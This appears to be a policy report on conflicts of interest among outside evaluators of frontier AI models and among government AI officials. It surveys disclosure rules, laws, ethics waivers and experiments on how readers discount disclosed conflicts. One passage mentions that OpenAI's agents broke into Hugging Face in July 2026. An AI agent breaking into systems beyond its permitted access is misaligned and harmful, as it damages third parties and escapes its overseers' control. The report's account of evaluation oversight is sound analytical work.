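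He is also right that AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back, but no declaration could. Nearly everyone who tests unreleased models depends on future access, so declaring that dependence wouldn't help readers choose between evaluators. Readers would benefit more from knowing that a company had threatened to end an evaluator's access, or had ended it after a harsh report.

### Laws, bills and pledges

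The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) suggests that third-party assessments could reduce conflicts of interest compared with a company's internal reviews. That seems right even for an evaluator with several ties, since a company judging its own product has the most to gain. The center is itself a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

US states have begun to write outside audits into law. Illinois now requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has told a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

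California enacted two laws on AI oversight in September 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which will check whether AI developers follow safety rules. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

What independence means in California will therefore depend largely on the working groups. They could ask auditors to declare when they worked at AI companies, what shares they hold in them and whether they have promised not to criticise one. A register would be convenient for these declarations, because an auditor could update one entry instead of writing a new statement for every client. It would work less well if evaluators could avoid it by calling their work something other than an audit. METR, for instance, didn't want people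 to describe its early tests as audits.

California lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December. A legal right to be there would make auditors less dependent on the company's goodwill, but it would not prevent the friendships that can develop when auditors and staff share an office for months.

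In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because the accord is a pledge, outsiders who doubt an auditor's independence have little to enforce.

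The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also provides for independent external evaluators of models that pose the most serious risks. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This is sensible in a small field, but it may discourage a strict definition of independence, because fewer evaluators would qualify and more companies would fail to find one.

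Canada has proposed something closer to mandatory disclosure, though only as guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to signal any potential conflicts of interest in how they produce and report their results. That would cover a promise not to criticise a company if evaluators saw the promise as a conflict. Many might not, for the same reason they might leave it off a form about financial interests.

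### Marriages, friendships and donors

Some of the closest ties between evaluators and AI companies don't appear in any contract. METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR itself began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023.

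A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator wasn't married to a board member during it. But people usually discuss a board seat before they accept it, and METR's reply doesn't establish when those discussions began. The FDA asks its advisers about financial interests they are still negotiating, and a similar question about spouses would have shown whether the discussions overlapped with the investigation.

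It's also hard to predict which way such a tie would push an investigator, because a safety specialist on the foundation's board might want outsiders to be tough on OpenAI. Now that METR has evaluators inside OpenAI, the marriage may matter more for future work than it did for the Hugging Face investigation. METR could keep the investigator off OpenAI projects or disclose the marriage in any report the investigator contributes to.

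The most sweeping criticism of METR's independence is SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, with about 35 employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR's staff, in Gyges's view, would mostly be spending time with their friends or their boss's friends.

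METR had disclosed much of this itself. Gyges quotes its statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

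Readers also cannot tell from the statement whether a particular evaluator has a close friend at the company she is judging. METR could be more specific without naming anyone. For example, it could write that two of the six people on an evaluation had partners or close friends at the company, and that neither of those two people wrote the conclusions.

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to testing models. This explains well why the ties are so common, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. It matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If five of METR's 35 employees had close friends at Anthropic, METR could easily assign other people. If 30 of them did, recusal would leave only five people, who might lack the right skills, and disclosure would be more practical.

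Companies could also use evaluators from outside this community, such as the contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its staff may well have fewer friends at Anthropic, but the firm sells technology services, so it too would need to declare its commercial interests.

Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use, and Gyges estimates they are worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces $10 million that METR recently received from a programme at the research organisation RAND back to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior positions at Coefficient.

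Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the RAND money for METR, but admits to having no proof. The $10 million is also a modest part of METR's income, about 14% if it was included in the roughly $71 million of commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months. Coefficient's main funders no longer profit personally from their Anthropic stake. For this chain of funding to bias an evaluation, METR's staff would have to worry about pleasing a donor two steps away and believe that the donor wanted good news about Anthropic. The old friendships seem more likely to influence METR's staff.

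Direct donations from people at AI companies are more worrying. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of these companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That is a high limit. If METR raised another $71 million, employees could give $35 million of it, and hundreds of early Anthropic staff now own enough shares to give that much on their own.

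*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an AI company's staff could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Anthropic's listing and its staff donation programme make this more plausible. An evaluator could let readers judge the risk by publishing the percentage of its funding that came from current or former employees of the company it evaluates. It wouldn't need to name the donors.

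Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The firm could examine marriages, friendships and gifts in confidence and publish only whether METR had put suitable people on each evaluation. This would protect the privacy of staff and their partners, and METR would no longer be the only judge of which of its conflicts it had mitigated.

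## What government officials declare today

Government officials who test or regulate frontier AI have stricter rules about money than private evaluators do. In the United States, an official can go to prison for helping decide a matter that affects her own shares. But her disclosure form does not require her to mention a promise never to criticise the company that gave her those shares.

### The ban on acting in one's own financial interest

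The main US rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009). It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. An official must also count the interests of her spouse, her minor children, her business partners, any outside organisation she helps run or works for, and any company with which she is negotiating a job. Section 208 therefore covers a spouse's shares and job negotiations, which private evaluators' own rules can miss.

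The ban extends to special government employees, who work up to 130 days a year, sometimes unpaid. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two in fiscal year 2026. In practice, the rule depends mostly on ethics officers, who review officials' finances and tell them which matters to avoid.

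A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) includes a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies, but not safety rules for every employer in the country. By the same logic, a licensing rule for frontier AI companies would count, and so would a decision about one company's model. A rule on how all employers may use AI probably wouldn't, so an official with Anthropic shares could help write it.

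The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the official's finances. The size of that effect is irrelevant, so she isn't exempt just because a damaging test result would cost her only $10,000. But the rule excludes speculative effects, so she could argue that a routine test wouldn't affect the share price at all. That argument is much weaker if the test could delay a major release.

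Under an exemption for small holdings, an official may work on a matter involving a company if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies it affects. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised this limit from $5,000. The limit is $25,000 when the total includes holdings in companies that aren't parties to the matter but would be affected by it. For instance, an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration may review a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of shares in the maker of its only competitor. For general rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all affected companies.

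Before Anthropic's stock market listing, a single share in the company could disqualify an official from working on a matter involving it, because the exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded securities. At the offer price of $83, she can now own 180 shares and still work on such a matter. Share options seem to fall outside the exemption, because they are missing from the regulation's list of securities, so a former employee who has sold all her shares but kept a few options could still be disqualified.

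Diversified funds are exempt regardless of their value, so a pension or index fund need not prevent an official from testing AI models. A fund concentrated in one industry is exempt only up to $50,000.

### Former employers and parting gifts

An official who has sold all her shares may still be loyal to the company. Under a separate ethics rule, she must stay out of a matter if a company she worked for in the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part if its need for her outweighs the concern.

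The Code of Federal Regulations uses an example to show how a financial interest differs from loyalty. An engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency inspects Waste Management, where he used to work and which will pay him a pension of $500 a month. Section 208 doesn't stop him from inspecting the company, because his findings are unlikely to affect its ability to pay the pension. But he should still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

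This rule is narrower than section 208 because it covers only matters that involve specific parties. Someone who left an AI company last month and sold her shares could help write a regulation for all frontier developers, although she would normally have to stay out of a decision about her old employer's model.

Another rule covers extraordinary payments. If a company gives a departing employee more than $10,000 outside its normal pay and benefits after learning that she may join the government, she must stay out of matters involving the company for two years from the date of payment. A one-off gift of unvested shares could trigger this rule, but shares given under an established policy for everyone who leaves for public service would not.

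### What goes on the forms, and who can read them

Senior officials file a public financial disclosure report, Form 278e. Less senior staff in posts with a higher risk of conflicts file a confidential one, Form 450, with their agency's ethics office. The federal regulation *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (eCFR, 2018) normally requires new senior officials to file within 30 days of starting work, though their agency can extend this by up to 90 days for good cause. They must then file every year by May 15 and report purchases and sales of shares within 45 days.

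Both forms have a section on agreements with employers. There, officials list:

- arrangements for a future job
- leave of absence from an old job
- continuing payments from a former employer, such as severance
- continuing membership of a former employer's benefit plan.

Neither form has a question about non-disparagement or confidentiality agreements. If an official is still receiving severance from a company in exchange for her silence, she has to report the payments but not what she promised in return.

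An agency would need approval from the Office of Government Ethics to add a question about such promises, according to the eCFR, and the answers would be confidential. So the government's AI testing centre could probably learn about its staff's agreements without an act of Congress, but the public wouldn't learn about them this way.

The public can request a senior official's form in writing, and the agency should normally make it available within 30 days of receiving it from the official. The Office of Government Ethics posts the forms of Senate-confirmed officials on its website. The forms give the value of shares in broad bands, so $2 million of shares appears as between $1 million and $5 million. The public cannot see confidential forms.

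The public may not learn about a recusal either. An official who steps aside often only has to tell her supervisor, and can do so orally. A journalist might find shares listed on a senior official's disclosure form but have no way to check whether she stayed out of decisions that affected them.

### An invented official

Suppose an engineer left a listed AI company six months ago and now works at the US government's AI testing centre. She owns $2 million of vested shares in the company, has promised not to criticise it, and has signed a confidentiality agreement covering its unreleased models and training methods. Assume her job requires her to file one of the two forms.

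| Tie | Must she declare it? | Who can see the declaration? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Yes | Ethics office, and the public if she is senior | She stays out of matters that would affect them, unless she sells or gets a waiver |
| Former job | Yes | Ethics office, and the public if she is senior | She normally stays out of matters involving the company for six more months |
| Promise not to criticise | No | Nobody | Nothing |
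| Confidentiality agreement | No | Nobody | Nothing under the ethics rules, though the contract still binds her |

She has to stay out of decisions about her old employer's models from her first day, before her form is due. She may also have to stay out of decisions about a rival's model if the result could affect the value of her shares, because she owns far more than the $25,000 limit. Her absence from these decisions is a serious loss for a testing centre with few staff.

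Selling the shares would solve much of this problem. If the government directs an official to sell, she may qualify for a certificate that lets her defer the capital gains tax, provided she gets it before the sale. Private evaluators can't get this certificate. Even with one, an official may have to wait months to sell if she is subject to a lock-up like the one on Anthropic's shares.

Once she has sold them, she can help write rules for the whole industry. Six months later, she can lead a test of her old employer's newest model. Her promise not to criticise the company is still in force, and her supervisor may not know about it. If the model does badly and a senator asks her at a public hearing whether the company is careless, she may answer vaguely because of her promise. The senator would probably mistake this for professional caution.

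She could voluntarily tell the ethics office about the promise, since the impartiality rule lets officials raise any circumstance that might make people doubt their impartiality. The office could then keep her off certain work or ask the company to release her from the promise. But if her contract resembled OpenAI's old exit agreements, even mentioning the promise would break it.

### Collin Burns

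The government can reject someone over a tie that the ethics rules would have allowed. In April 2026 the Trump administration pushed Collin Burns out as head of the testing centre after four days because of ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight*. The Daily Signal reports instead that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Energy Department. It first reported that Burns would leave the centre, then changed the story.

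Neither account confirms that Burns had given up Anthropic shares. If Burns still owned a large stake, section 208 would have kept the new director out of decisions about Anthropic's models and perhaps its rivals' too, making the centre very hard to run. If Burns had no financial interest in Anthropic, the main obstacle would have been the one-year rule on former employers, and the department could have authorised an exception.

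The reason may have been political. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk", as The Daily Signal notes. Because of that dispute, the administration might not have wanted a recent Anthropic employee testing AI models, whether or not the person owned shares. It might also have worried that Burns would be too lenient, an ordinary conflict-of-interest concern. The published accounts don't show which worry mattered more.

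A new senior official has 30 days to file a financial disclosure form, and Burns was gone in four days, so the form wouldn't have helped the public judge Burns's ties to Anthropic. The White House didn't need the form to learn about the Anthropic job, which would be on any CV.

### David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. As an unpaid special government employee, he could keep working in private industry.

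Sacks and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*.

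Ethics waivers allowed him to work on policies affecting these companies. Section 208 lets the official responsible for an appointment waive the ban if the appointee first discloses the financial interest in full. The official must grant the waiver in advance and in writing, and must determine that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. The government can grant a separate kind of waiver to a member of an advisory committee if it decides that it needs the person's expertise enough to accept the risk of a conflict.

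White House counsel David Warrington signed a waiver for Sacks on March 5, 2025. It covered matters "of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. That would let Sacks work on industry-wide rules, but not automatically on a decision about one company. He received a second waiver for AI. *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the waivers said he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence him.

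Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. The Lever pointed out that Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the first one. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Sacks's financial disclosure form wasn't publicly available, so nobody outside government could check the waiver's claims.

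Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest, saying that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that his government work had cost him money. His sales support part of this reply, since an adviser who only wanted to enrich himself could have sold much less. The 400 investments may also be worth very little to him if most are tiny stakes held through a fund. But outsiders needed his form to find out whether that was so, because the waivers gave the White House's conclusion without enough of the evidence.

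In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Sacks how many days he had worked for the government and whether he had exceeded the limit for a temporary adviser. By July 2026, SAN was describing him as an outside White House adviser, and he was still arguing publicly about AI policy. When officials considered restricting Chinese models, he wrote that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. Companies that build products on cheap Chinese models would gain if he won that argument, and a venture capitalist might well own some of them. Section 208 applies only to people who hold a government post, so an adviser who has left government can lobby his old colleagues on such questions without a waiver.

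### Britain and the European Union

The Civil Service Management Code requires British civil servants to tell their department about business interests and shares that they or their immediate family hold, if their official position could help them further those interests. The department can then tell them to sell. These rules cover staff of the AI Security Institute, who are civil servants. Departments publish some of the outside interests of their most senior people, but the public sees very little about a typical tester. A promise not to criticise a former employer is neither a business interest nor a share, so a civil servant could easily leave it out of a declaration.

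Ministers can ask for more when they appoint someone from the industry. In June 2023 they chose Ian Hogarth to chair the government's AI taskforce, which later became the institute. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, or safety tools for them. He stayed with his venture capital firm, Plural, so he kept some financial ties to the AI industry, but the sales removed his personal stakes in the companies his team was most likely to test. The sales are also easier for outsiders to judge than Sacks's waivers, because they can understand that Hogarth no longer owns shares in Anthropic without knowing how rich he is.

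The EU publishes more about some of its outside experts. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel can formally warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of AI companies and declare their interests, and the Commission must publish these declarations. In the United States, outside experts on government advisory committees usually file the confidential form.

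The act doesn't specify which interests the experts must declare, so much depends on what the Commission asks them. The AI Office's staff follow the general rules for EU officials. Candidates must tell the Commission about any actual or potential conflict of interest before it hires them, and officials must report personal interests that could impair their independence in a case. These duties cover more than the agreements listed on the American forms, and could extend to a promise not to criticise an AI company. But the public wouldn't normally see a candidate's answer.

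## How readers and decision-makers respond to a disclosed conflict

A declaration of interests helps readers only if they respond to it sensibly. The usual case for disclosure assumes that people discount by roughly the right amount, where discounting means adjusting how far they trust a statement after learning of the speaker's tie. Most of the experiments suggest that people don't, although their errors run in different directions.

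### How much to discount

Suppose that 30% of the models sent for testing have a serious problem. An evaluator with no ties mistakenly passes 20% of those models and correctly passes 90% of the sound ones. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer is more lenient, and passes 40% of the models with a serious problem and 95% of the sound ones. If the shareholder passes a model, the chance that it has a serious problem is:

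P(problem | pass) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

| What the reader has | Chance of a serious problem after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| A report from an evaluator with no ties | 9% | 77% |
| A report from the shareholder | 15% | 84% |
| No report | 30% | 30% |

A reader who doesn't know that the evaluator owns shares will estimate the risk after a pass at 9%, when it is really 15%. If she learns of the shares and disregards the report, she returns to her original estimate of 30%, which is further from the truth than 9%. She should trust a fail from the shareholder more than one from a neutral evaluator, because the shareholder had a reason to be lenient.

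Cain argues in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, that disclosure works only under conditions that often fail to hold. Readers must be able to estimate how far the tie influenced the speaker and correct for it, and the disclosure itself must not do harm that they fail to correct. To correct for an evaluator's shares in an AI company, for example, a reader has to know how lenient evaluators who own shares are, and nobody seems to have measured that.

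Disclosure can hurt even a reader who reasons perfectly. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models an expert who sometimes has no information and sometimes keeps quiet about what she knows. A decision-maker who knows that the expert leans towards good news takes her silence as a sign of bad news. When the expert knew nothing, this suspicion leads to a worse decision than a neutral reading would. In the model, mandatory disclosure hurts the decision-maker if the expert's bias is small. For example, an official might wrongly suspect bad news when an evaluator with a few shares in the developer says nothing about an AI system's cyberattack skills because she never tested them. The evaluator could prevent this by listing what she tested.

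### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) published the experiment in an article, and Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the full results.

Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for each jar, which the experimenter passed to an estimator. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then made their own estimate.

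An estimator earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, and an estimator who was more than $5 out earned nothing. The advisers fell into three groups:

- **Paid for accuracy.** These advisers earned money on the same scale as the estimators, so both wanted a correct estimate. A note told the estimators this.
- **Hidden conflict.** These advisers earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, from $1 for an excess of 50 cents up to $5.50 for an excess of more than $5. The estimators didn't know.
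- **Disclosed conflict.** These advisers had the same incentive to push estimates up, but a note in large bold type under their advice told the estimators about it.

Advisers also privately recorded what they thought each jar was worth and could earn up to $2 for getting it right. The average jar held $18.16.

| Average per jar | Paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
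| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict reduced estimators' pay by 34 cents a jar, about a fifth, and raised advisers' pay by 36 cents. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the changes in pay fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.052 and 0.07).

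Estimators discounted advice more when the conflict was disclosed, but advisers also inflated it much more, partly to make up for the discount they expected. With a hidden conflict, advice was $3.68 higher than when advisers were paid for accuracy, and estimates were $2.60 higher, so estimators removed about 29% of the inflation. With a disclosed conflict, they removed about 49%, but advice was $7.68 higher, so estimates were still $3.93 higher.

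If the advisers had given the same advice as when their conflict was hidden, a 49% discount would have left only about $1.90 of the inflation, and disclosure would have helped. This assumes that estimators would have discounted the smaller inflation by the same proportion, and the increase in discounting wasn't statistically significant. Still, the figures suggest that disclosure did harm mainly by changing the advice. A reader of an AI evaluation may therefore benefit from a declaration if the evaluator would have written the same report without one.

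Estimates in the disclosed group averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true average, because students generally undervalued the jars and the inflated advice happened to push their estimates up. But those estimates were also more scattered, and the typical error grew. Cain therefore also measured errors against what advisers who were paid for accuracy thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the average error rose from $4.52 to $6.20 with disclosure.

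A follow-up in the same dissertation, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which people judged more accurately. Each adviser wrote out the disclosure by hand, and advisers and estimators stayed in the same pairs for four rounds. This time disclosure clearly increased discounting, from about $11,200 to $25,600, but advisers also raised their suggestions by about $19,300. With disclosure, estimators earned 87 cents a house instead of $1.37, a statistically significant loss.

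People may discount a conflicted source too little because they find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one, and told others that it was random. The students' answers shifted towards the misleading figures, and the different warnings made no significant difference. A headline figure in a safety report, such as the share of attacks that a model blocked, could similarly influence even a reader who knows who paid for the test.

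### Experiments that found less harm

Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found the result stated in their title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. Unlike the coin-jar team, they measured how advisers expected decision-makers to react to their advice. The advisers didn't expect disclosure to make much difference, so they had little reason to exaggerate, and they didn't find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Disclosure hurts the people it is meant to help mainly by leading advisers to exaggerate more, so it does less harm if they don't. But disclosure didn't make decision-makers better off in this experiment either.

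In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy returned to the coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That competition rewards accuracy because clients want to know what the jar is worth. AI evaluators usually need the company they are testing to give them access, so competition between them could just as easily reward leniency.

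Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, offer a reason why laboratory experiments disagree about disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A person who knows this can disregard the advice. An AI evaluator with a contractual tie to a company is much more likely to be honest but interpret ambiguous results in its favor, and a reader can't correct for that by ignoring the report.

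Disclosing a conflict can also make a speaker seem more honest. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests this is one reason people generally discount the claims of those with conflicts too little. METR's frank statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees might have this effect. Candour is some evidence of honesty, so readers can reasonably give credit for it, but the ties are still a reason for caution.

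### Journal reviewers who didn't react

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested scientific reviewers on real submissions to a medical journal, the Annals of Emergency Medicine. These reviewers judge papers regularly, whereas students in a laboratory have no training in judging advice about coins.

Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 papers. For each paper, software randomly chose whether the first reviewer saw the authors' declarations, then alternated for each subsequent reviewer, so most papers had some reviewers who saw the declarations and some who didn't. Nobody told the reviewers who the authors were, and the editors didn't know about the trial.

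Reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.74 from those who saw the declarations and 2.70 from those who didn't. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. If anything, knowing about the conflict raised these papers' ratings slightly, by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), and it is unlikely to have lowered them by more than 0.05 points on average. Editors had previously said they would need a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

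Of the reviewers who answered a later survey, 78% recalled seeing the declaration. They said conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But 81% of those asked whether the declaration had affected their written comments said "not at all".

Reviewers may have under-reacted, but the trial can't establish that, because nobody knows how biased the papers were. Many of the declared conflicts were fairly innocent. The form asked about any grant, and more of the papers with a declared conflict reported government money (140) than commercial money (115). Reviewers are probably right to disregard a government grant. For the commercially funded papers alone, the difference was 0.03 points, but the interval ran from −0.24 to 0.30, so the trial could have missed a modest markdown for the papers where one made most sense.

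John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a declared conflict of interest. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid an author could recommend rejection, check the methods more carefully or ask another expert, and there is no agreement on which is right. They suggest that editors might bring in an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods when a conflict is serious.

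### Doctors who marked down good trials

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found a very different reaction in an experiment published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the design. The researchers gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality. It also named either a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, or didn't mention funding.

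The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and trusted the good ones more. But if a company had paid for a trial, they considered it less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH.

Doctors considered company-funded trials less credible even when the trials were large and well designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who wrote that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods.

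The doctors could defend trusting company-funded trials less because, as The Incidental Economist notes, a summary can't show whether a company withheld data, hid an earlier trial that failed or hired someone to write the paper. If companies do these things more often than other funders, it makes sense to trust their trials somewhat less, even when they look excellent. The Cochrane review of sponsored trials also supports some distrust. But nobody knows how much is warranted, and a doctor who is too distrustful will ignore good drugs.

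The experiment may also exaggerate how strongly doctors react at work. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) says the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding. The doctors also read three summaries with different funders, which made the funding hard to miss. John and colleagues suspect that doctors in such studies know they are supposed to distrust industry and answer accordingly. They cite an experiment in which people saw only one summary, and the disclosure had no effect on how credible they found it.

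Other trials with doctors also found little reaction. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts in an abstract had a large impact on confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug to be about as reliable and relevant whether or not they saw that industry had funded it, despite their critical attitudes towards the industry. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible. Those who received money or visits from drug companies found it more credible, so a reader's own ties may matter as much as the author's.

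Readers of AI evaluations would make the doctors' mistake if they distrusted every report by a former OpenAI employee equally. A report that publishes its test runs and scoring rules deserves more trust than one that gives only a verdict, because it leaves less room for bias.

### Advice that people distrust and follow anyway

A reader can privately discount advice and still act on it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) demonstrated this in an experiment with 240 members of the public, recruited to a research truck in Pittsburgh. Half advised a stranger on which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A offered better prizes, and in a pilot test 98% of people preferred it.

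In one experiment, 93% of people picked die A when their advisers had nothing to gain. The other advisers got to roll a die themselves only if the person they advised picked die B. Of the people they advised, 42% picked B when the advisers did not disclose this, and 76% picked B when the advisers had to disclose it in writing.

Some of this gap might reflect the advice itself, because advisers recommended B slightly more often when they disclosed (88% against 77%). But the gap remains among people whose adviser recommended B, of whom 53% followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it. These people could see the full list of prizes, so the adviser had no extra information.

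People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable saying no. Sah and colleagues call this the "panhandler effect" because the disclosure works like a beggar's request. People hear "I gain if you choose B" as "please choose B". They have since studied a related effect called insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation.

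Across six experiments, they found that the pressure was weaker if:

- the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser
- the adviser and the person advised didn't both know that the other knew about it
- the person could change their mind later
- the person could decide in private.

An official who reads an evaluation alone can usually revise her opinion in private. She is under more pressure in a meeting where an evaluator she has known for years mentions that delaying the model's release would cost him money. Her department could reduce that pressure by having its ethics office send her his declaration beforehand and not asking her to decide while he is in the room.

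### Patients and the payments register

The US register Open Payments is a national test of disclosure. Since 2014, it has let anyone look up what drug and device companies have paid their doctor. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, surveyed 2,180 adults just before or as the data came out and again two years later. They compared people in most states with people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where similar information was already public.

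By 2016, 13% of respondents knew that information on industry payments to doctors was available, and only 3% knew whether their own doctor had received any. An earlier survey had found that 1.5% of people had used the payments register. Yet about 65% of patients saw a doctor who had taken industry money in the previous year.

Kanter and colleagues found that the register increased the share of people who knew the information existed by 9.6 percentage points. Much of this effect came from a decline in the comparison group. Before adjustment, awareness rose by 3.2 points in the newly covered states and fell by 6.7 points in the three comparison states, perhaps because news coverage had briefly raised it there before the first survey. The register had no detectable effect on whether people knew about their own doctor.

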